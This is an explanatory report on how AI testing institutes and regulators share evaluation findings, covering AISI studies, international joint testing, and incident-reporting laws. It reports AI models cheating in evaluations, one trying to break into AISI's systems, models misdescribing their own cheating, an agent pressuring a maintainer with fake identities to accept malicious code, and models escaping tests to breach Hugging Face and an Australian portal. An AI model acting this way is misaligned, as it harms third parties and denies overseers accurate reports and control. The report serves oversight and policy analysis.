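# Sharing AI test findings across regulators without leaking trade secrets or exploits

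## What does a test finding contain, and why would regulators pool it?

Companies and governments test new AI models for dangerous behaviour, usually before release and often again after it. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Evaluators test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to defeat them. A test finding is what an evaluator learned about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, together with the evidence for it.

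Developers sell the same model in many countries, so a finding made in London also matters in Brussels and Tokyo. Sharing it can reveal a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Sharing can also spread hazardous detail, the part of a finding that would help someone cause the harm it describes. Bank supervisors, air safety bodies and the people who handle software flaws have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, while governments that test AI models have dealt with it for about three years.

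### Who does the testing

Developers do the most testing, because they own the model, can run it with its safeguards off and can look inside it. Since 2023 governments have also set up public AI testing institutes to evaluate advanced models, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026 and, by October, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

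Both institutes test by agreement with the companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator in the stricter sense because it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can itself evaluate models. People who talk about "regulators" sharing AI findings usually mean all of these bodies. Outside evaluators, including the research group METR and security firms such as Dreadnode, work alongside them.

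The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists what AISI looks at: hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people. For much of this work, evaluators use a more dangerous model than the public ever sees, to learn what the model could do if someone got past its defences. NIST notes that developers frequently give the US centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI can switch off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

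### Taking a finding apart

Suppose an institute tests a model, Model M, a month before its launch. With the filters off, Model M helps a person of modest skill break into a kind of company network that they couldn't otherwise get into. The institute now has a file on Model M, and parts of it carry very different risks. One part records elicitation, the techniques evaluators use to draw a capability out of a model.

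| Layer of the file | Who would gain from a leak | What a foreign regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: Model M gives substantial help with a cyberattack | Rivals and investors, who hear of trouble before launch; attackers, who learn which model to go after | Question the developer, warn network operators, test Model M sooner |
| Scores: success rate, time and cost per attempt | Rivals, a little | Judge how many attackers could afford it; compare Model M with other models |
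| Test method: the simulated network, the rules, the scoring | Developers who want to train for the test | Repeat the test on Model M or on another model |
| Elicitation: prompts, tools, computing budget, ways round safeguards | Attackers, who could draw out the same help; rivals, where the technique came from the developer | Avoid a false all-clear from testing too weakly |
| Transcripts and any working exploit | Attackers above all | Check that Model M really did what the scores suggest |
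| Internals: design, training, hidden reasoning, how the filters work | Rivals; attackers looking for gaps in the filters | Work out the cause, and whether related models share it |

Institutes already publish scores quite freely. On 1 December 2026 AISI released results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. The cost figure is more useful to a foreign regulator than the bare conclusion, because it shows that almost anyone could afford such an attack if the safeguards failed.

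But scores are hard to interpret without the elicitation layer. AISI has shown that raising an agent's compute limit changes the capability that a test measures. If a second institute gave Model M a small compute budget and got a low score, the score might reflect the budget more than the model's capability.

Transcripts are the hardest layer to handle. AISI reviews them by hand before publishing capability results, to make sure a model has not cheated to inflate its score. A foreign regulator checking the Model M finding would need them for the same reason. They are also what an attacker would most want. For a cyber finding, the best proof that the attack works may be the attack itself, so the evidence can be very hard to separate from the hazardous detail.

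Model internals pose a greater trade secret problem, and evaluators do not always see them. For example, AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied how models cheat.

### A real finding: five models that cheated

That study, which AISI published on 21 July 2026, shows how an institute divides up a real file. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to hack within a stated scope to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that takes a shortcut to the goal and is either out of scope or forbidden by the rules. The label does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

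AISI had a separate language model read the full record of each run and mark any cheating, and checked this monitor against cases that people had identified by hand. All five models attempted to cheat without being prompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were 12.6% and 11.4%, and those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1% and 7.8%. These rates count attempts, and they are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. AISI believes that its published capability results include no undetected cheating.

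Asking the models afterwards about what they had done was of limited use. Their answers did not consistently acknowledge it, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI published the conclusion, the scores, an outline of the method, the main kinds of cheating and a few short quotations from the models' reasoning and answers. It withheld the contents of the tasks and the full transcripts. One common way of cheating was to search the internet for solutions, so putting the full test online would soon make it much less useful.

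AISI also did not name the model in the most alarming case it described. A mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible to solve, and the model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. A regulator abroad could learn from the post to look for cheating in its own tests, but it would not know which developer to contact about the attempted break-in.

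### Why pool findings at all

The simplest reason to pool findings is that the same model is sold in many countries. If only one government knows the test results for Model M, network operators elsewhere remain exposed to a danger that testers have already measured.

Flaws also recur across models from different companies. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in late July 2026 in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, with open internet access, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and a human maintainer refused. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much the same in 29.2% of AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A regulator that had heard about the first case would have had good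 reason to look for the same behavior in other companies' models.

Findings about one model can also give early warning about models that do not exist yet. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a finding about Model M gives other governments roughly half a year before anyone can download a comparable model, which no company could then withdraw.

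Few countries could produce such a finding themselves. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Testing before release also depends on a developer handing over the model, which money and skilled staff do not guarantee. Institutes have formed an international network to compare methods, but members without a model to test can do little with them.

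### What pooling can cost

Every extra recipient is another place the file can leak from, and nobody can recall a working exploit once it is out. The damage from a leaked conclusion may fade after the developer fixes the problem, but leaked elicitation techniques could keep working against other companies' models.

An institute could also lose its already fragile access to models after a leak. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, reportedly to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November AISI was testing a pre-release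 version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a precaution was enough to briefly interrupt a close ally's access, a leak traced to a foreign regulator would probably do more harm.

The third drawback gets less attention, and it would arise even if nothing leaked. When many regulators rely on one evaluator, they all repeat that evaluator's mistakes. Dreadnode's audit of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, gives an idea of how large those mistakes can be. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Dreadnode's audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), examined 22 models and found that 37.1% of all passes under baseline conditions involved cheating. The gap between the two percentages overstates the disagreement, because the first is a share of logs and the second is a share of successful runs. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so a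 regulator that adopted the pass rate would have overrated their hacking ability by more than half.

Errors can also make a system look safer than it is. If a mistake in the set-up makes a task impossible, the system will score zero, which looks reassuring to anyone who sees only the score. Independent testing is the obvious protection, and pooling weakens it if regulators treat a shared finding as a reason not to test. Sharing the method and the transcripts would let recipients catch mistakes, but the transcripts also contain most of the hazardous detail.

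### Sharing, reporting and response

Model M's file could travel through several kinds of channel, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes three. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, generally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and usually the law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it in real time, done mostly by the affected developer's own staff.

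An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. AISI's July test counts as an incident because agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope across 122 runs, though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI later published its lessons for other evaluators, which is an example of information sharing.

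A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. An example would be if the institute testing Model M had mistakenly left a route to the internet open, but no agent had used it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing near misses should generally be voluntary, because very broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but such duties would bind the Forum's members, and its brief supports the claim with reasoning and analogy rather than data.

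The finding about Model M is neither an incident nor a near miss, because the model did what its testers asked, inside a test, and nobody was harmed. A rule limited to incidents would not cover it, however alarming the result. The Forum's member companies agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about capabilities of this kind, among other things. Governments are not parties to that agreement, so an institute that wants to warn its counterparts abroad needs another channel.

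## What do governments already tell each other about dangerous models?

An institute that wants to warn other governments about Model M would probably start with the network where the testing institutes already meet. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science of evaluation, and Britain is its coordinator for 2026.

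At the founding meeting in San Francisco, members committed to share research findings, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools. Thurnherr notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) that they agreed to do this "as appropriate". That phrase lets each member decide what to pass on, so Britain could withhold the Model M file from Japan without breaking a promise.

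### What the joint tests pooled

The network ran its first joint test just before that meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on public benchmarks. They wanted to know whether the same tests would give them the same results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to show much about the model.

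Teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States got different scores when they tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, even though all three gave it eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore's team got a score of 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. With that fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

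On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, the American team got a score of 82.7, the British team 73.3 and the Singaporean team 77.5. The American score was higher because that team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two used basic instructions.

Swapping transcripts solved the first of these puzzles, and it was easy because the model was public and the questions were school maths problems. Transcripts of hacking tests would be much harder to share.

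The second exercise, for a meeting in Paris in February 2025, was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes how members tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up equally well in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. They produced 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades. The automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but the reviewers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

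Britain led a cyber strand of the same exercise. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, in English and in Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from France. The French prompts came from an internal benchmark, so France gave its partners test material it had not made for the public. Members examined the logs with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and agreed on prompts beforehand. This saved much of the time they had spent reconciling results in November.

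The third exercise moved on to agents, meaning AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cybersecurity. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. Some members have also worked in pairs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents can do ordinary office work without leaking data.

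These exercises show that governments can share test methods, logs and even private benchmarks, but they are weak evidence about whether governments can share dangerous findings. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were all available to download, so no company had to consent and no member had to reveal anything it had learned in confidence. The network also said that the Paris results could not be used to judge whether any of the models was safe to release.

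### What the network's guidance leaves open

When members met in San Diego in late 2025, they agreed that evaluators should check transcripts for problems, state their uncertainty, make the main findings clear to policymakers, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat a test. They did not agree on what evaluators should withhold, which AISI's account lists as an open question.

The network finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation and keep proper logs. It is mainly for evaluators outside government. If two institutes followed it, their scores for Model M would be easier to compare, and whoever received a finding would know better what to ask.

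Canada's institute addressed the open question in a separate piece. As AISI summarises it, Canada's position is that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets and insights into how to break safeguards. Withholding these also stops developers from training on the test. The rule is sensible for a public report, but it applies to foreign regulators much as it does to any other reader, and they may need the withheld material to check the result.

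### Arrangements between two governments

The United States and Britain have cooperated more closely than the network has. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding under which their institutes would develop common tests, exchange staff and share information about the risks of advanced models. Later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released.

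So two governments have worked together on unreleased models, which the network's joint exercises did not cover. But the companies had agreed to give both institutes access, so neither institute had to share a secret that a company had entrusted to it alone. Having to share such a secret would be the harder case for Model M.

The EU AI Office takes part in the network and, according to the European Commission, contributed to the third joint test. In November 2024 the Commission also signed an administrative arrangement with Singapore that covers exchanging information and jointly testing general-purpose models. Such an arrangement gives officials a contact and a list of things to work on, but it does not settle whether the AI Office may lawfully send a company's trade secrets abroad.

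### Thurnherr's two questions

In March 2025 Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to tell the rest of the network. An institute begins with a piece of information that would be useful to others, and then answers two questions about it:

1. Could it include sensitive proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or add to national security risks?

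Each answer can be yes, no or unclear, and together they put the information in one of three classes.

| Class | Answers | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | No to both | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons from running an institute | Share with the whole network |
| "Gray area" | At least one unclear, neither yes | Detailed test methods; results of tests on released models; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out | Decide case by case |
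| "High trust" | Yes to at least one | Results of pre-release tests, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; model weights; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

The same test result therefore changes class on the day the model is released. Thurnherr's reasoning is mostly about trust. Before release, a leak could give valuable information to the developer's competitors or a rival state, and the developer might then stop cooperating. The risk is lower after release, although a developer could still resent an institute that published detailed results without asking.

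But Thurnherr also identifies three benefits of sharing. Companies would face fewer conflicting demands if institutes agreed on standards, smaller institutes could contribute sooner, and countries without frontier developers would have more reason to trust countries that have them.

The institute has its finding on Model M a month before launch, when a warning would be most useful to network operators abroad. Yet under the framework, although the institute might tell an ally then, most of those operators' governments, including Kenya's, would have to wait.

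Launching a model reduces the commercial damage from a leak, because rivals can then test the model themselves, but it can make a leaked elicitation technique more dangerous. An attacker who learned how to get round Model M's safeguards before launch couldn't use the technique until they could buy access to the model. A single class for "evaluation results" hides this difference, and Thurnherr acknowledges that future work should split the categories more finely. An institute could apply the two questions separately to each layer of the file. It might then send the bare conclusion early and hold back the elicitation techniques even after launch.

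Much of what institutes have done since fits the framework. They share standards and software widely, and they often publish findings once a model is out. In October 2026, for example, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack on an open-source project in July. Anthropic did its own analysis, and governments that had no part in the test could read both.

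The framework was less accurate about who would withhold information. Thurnherr treated the British and American institutes as a pair, both close to frontier developers and both deciding what to tell everyone else. The paper did warn that they might lose this advantage, and in September 2026 Britain nearly did, after the American institute intervened.

### Britain loses access, then regains it

The dispute grew out of US limits on foreign access to AI models. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). The Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could bypass the models' guardrails, according to Jones (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Foreign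 users later regained access, but they had learned that they could lose it without warning.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their restricted-access programmes for new frontier models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

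Meanwhile the administration was building its own testing system. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to measure, before release, how well advanced American models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the framework by early August. Participation is voluntary for developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes growing concern by September about how little the administration had disclosed about its security framework.

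Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to US organisations. AISI did not get to test it before launch, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, which it released for general use, but with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. British testers could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but they did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

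The Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI continued to work closely with developers, "including Anthropic". But the decision caused private concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report Ticong summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Some in Britain feared that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

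On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The companies had released several models two days before Politico's report, and Kelly, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), understood the request to cover them. If so, AISI lost early access and any special testing versions, but it could still test the ordinary products, which were already on sale.

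Later accounts disagree about what happened first. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the press had reported that restriction by 9 September, two weeks before the request became public. Both could be true if the White House made the request well before it became public. A senior US official did tell Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's Astra in early September. Perhaps the policy was newer, or less consistent, than the official suggested.

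The Americans gave two reasons: the United States should review the models first because the developers are American companies, and it wanted to secure its own systems before partners received them. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

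A model that can find flaws in widely used software is a serious danger to everyone who has not yet fixed them. That is a better reason for a short delay than for a rule that puts Americans first, because British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and their government also needs time to prepare. Keeping the model from an ally may also have done little to protect it from theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian in October that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

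The United States could have met both governments' needs by testing the model first and giving Britain the results. That would have been a true exchange of findings and would have shown whether the partnership works when only one partner has the model. But Britain would have had to rely on American tests it could not repeat.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times, citing Reuters, says Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report. AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the report was right, at least for OpenAI.

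Britain continued to pursue regulation. Narayan was due to argue in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and also planned to tighten the rules under which operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Trump, by contrast, argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

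The public reports of this episode show no leaks. Britain's access depended on the goodwill of the companies and, it turned out, of the White House. If AISI lost access again, network members that rely on British results would also learn less, even if the sharing rules stayed the same.

### What could rivals share?

China does not belong to the network, and Thurnherr's framework was not designed for a recipient like it. Allies mainly worry that a finding they share will leak, but a rival may use the finding itself. If the United States told China that Model M could break into company networks, it would also reveal something about how advanced American models were, and the supporting evidence might help China build or attack such a model.

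*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) considers what a country might lose by working with a rival in each of four areas of safety research. Some safety work also makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful. Joint work can also expose secrets, for example when it involves tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a rival could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

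The study found two areas particularly well suited to cooperation: verification (ways for each side to check what the other is doing with AI) and protocols (agreed procedures). It compared such cooperation to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, while still opponents, worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. They could do this without giving each other weapon designs.

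This comparison is limited because a nuclear explosion can be measured from a distance, while a model's ability to hack shows up only when someone runs the model, often with special access. But the general approach could work for some AI findings. Two rivals might agree on how to keep a test agent off the open internet, or on what counts as an incident. Each could then test its own models and say whether it had found a particular kind of behaviour, without sharing prompts, transcripts or scores.

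Publication may be enough to share findings on released models. AISI's account of the Mythos 5 attack is available in both China and Japan, and a Chinese laboratory could look for the same behaviour in its own agents. Pre-release findings are much harder to share. A government that already hesitates to give an ally early access is unlikely to give a rival early results, and the rival would have little reason to believe those results without the evidence.

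## What must developers report, and who may see the report?

Laws that require developers to report are newer than the testing institutes. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. A foreign regulator would want to know which events each law requires developers to report, and whether the authority that receives a report may share it.

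| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality and onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A "serious incident" that harms people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets; exchange outside the EU is possible on conditions |
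| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually means injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from the public records law; the state may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | New York State, which is setting up an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | The state's records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and material that could endanger safety |
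| Federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | A "control incident" or near miss | None that binds | NIST, the NSA and CISA | General federal records law, which exempts trade secrets |

### The European duty

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

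The Act's definition requires actual damage, so near misses do not count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what does: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define undue delay in days, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines. The Code is a set of commitments, published in 2025, that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers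 that don't sign must still report incidents, but the Code's deadlines don't bind them.

Unlike the other deadlines, the five-day deadline has no matching harm in the Act's list, which does not mention cybersecurity. This mismatch became important in the summer of 2026.

The EU AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to protect any trade secrets in the reports they receive. Regulators outside the EU, such as those in Japan or the UK, have no automatic right to see these reports.

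### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "critical safety incident" under the law is any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
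- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone gets hurt. The law also defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

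California law is unusually explicit about who may see an incident report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot use it to obtain them. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 2027, the Office must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports.

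Foreign governments are not on that list, although the harm can easily happen abroad. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script* that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Even if the breach had met California's threshold, the law gave the state no express power to forward the report to Australia. The annual summary will be public, but it may be nearly empty. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition.

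An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied its safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition instead. Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition, and both states cut the deadline to 72 hours. This is simpler for developers, who can apply one test in all three states, but an event that falls outside the definition in one state will probably fall outside it in the others.

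Shorter deadlines may help less than they seem to, because they generally run from when the developer discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model under test sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before any reporting deadline would have started to run. Automated monitoring will not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

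Federal law has not displaced any of these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that American reporting requirements still rested largely on the states and that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. California's emergency office may designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then follow that instead.

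A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks on their own systems. The federal rule implementing it was still waiting for White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). If an AI agent broke into a power company's systems, the company would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

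### The October practices

A much broader definition of an incident came on 16 October 2026 from three federal bodies: NIST (the standards agency that houses the American testing centre), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI, and the document does not limit it to systems that surpass people.

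Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator imposed. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Another Anthropic case shows how much this adds. The company told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The episode hurt no one and compromised no system, so the European and Californian duties would almost certainly not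 apply, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident.

At a NIST workshop in May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a working definition of "AI-induced incidents" that required the AI system to have caused harm. By October, after escapes that summer, the federal agencies had dropped that requirement for control incidents.

The word "uninstructed" also excludes some attacks. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The distinction helps identify causes, because a tricked model and a model that ignores its limits need different fixes, but a foreign regulator would want to hear about both.

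The practices encourage developers to notify the government and share information publicly, and Hoefer describes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. These steps are voluntary, although the White House separately told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately. The agencies have not finished working out how to share information once it is reported. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists "incident information sharing" among the areas for future work.

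### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the EU AI Office. It published a technical report on 26 August and allowed METR to investigate. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, relays two details that a regulator would want: the models had been running with reduced safeguards, and investigators found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but had let training continue.

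The signals in May, about two months before the break-in, look like a near miss or at least a warning. No American or European law required OpenAI to report them, and nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the break-in.

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's wording suggests why. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The deception clause comes closest to applying, but it would require evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

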